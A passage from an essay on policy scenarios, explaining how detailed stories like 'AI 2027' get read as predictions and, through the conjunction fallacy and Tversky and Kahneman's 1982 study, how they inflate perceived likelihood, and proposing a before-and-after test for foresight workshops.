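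The main objection to scenarios is that readers take them as predictions whatever the authors say. Pearl, who once published a book of hypothetical scenarios, told readers not to base decisions on them, but some asked for advice anyway. *Europe 2031* said that "the exact dates and events are not the point", yet within days people were admiring the story because one of its events had come true three years early. *AI 2027* was meant as a prediction, and Krishnan's anger at the change of dates shows that some people in government judged it as one.

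A detailed story is nearly always less likely than it feels. If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole plot has a chance of:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Adding a step to a scenario makes it less probable, though it may make it more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman showed this in 1982 with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension at 0.47%. The invasion provides a reason for the suspension, but the two together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

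These were professional forecasters, so a busy minister is unlikely to avoid the same mistake. The mistake isn't always harmful. If officials underestimate a danger because they have never pictured it, a story that inflates their estimate could bring it closer to the truth. The story could equally lead them to prepare for the disaster it describes and ignore others that are less vivid.

Foresight units could test whether a scenario helps officials think more broadly or whether they read it as a prediction. Before a workshop and again a week afterwards, officials would write down probabilities for a dozen events, half of them from the scenario and half equally plausible ones that it leaves out. If the scenario helps them think more broadly, their estimates for both halves should change, and they should be able to name more dangers than before. If only their estimates for the scenario's events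 rise, they have read it as a prediction.
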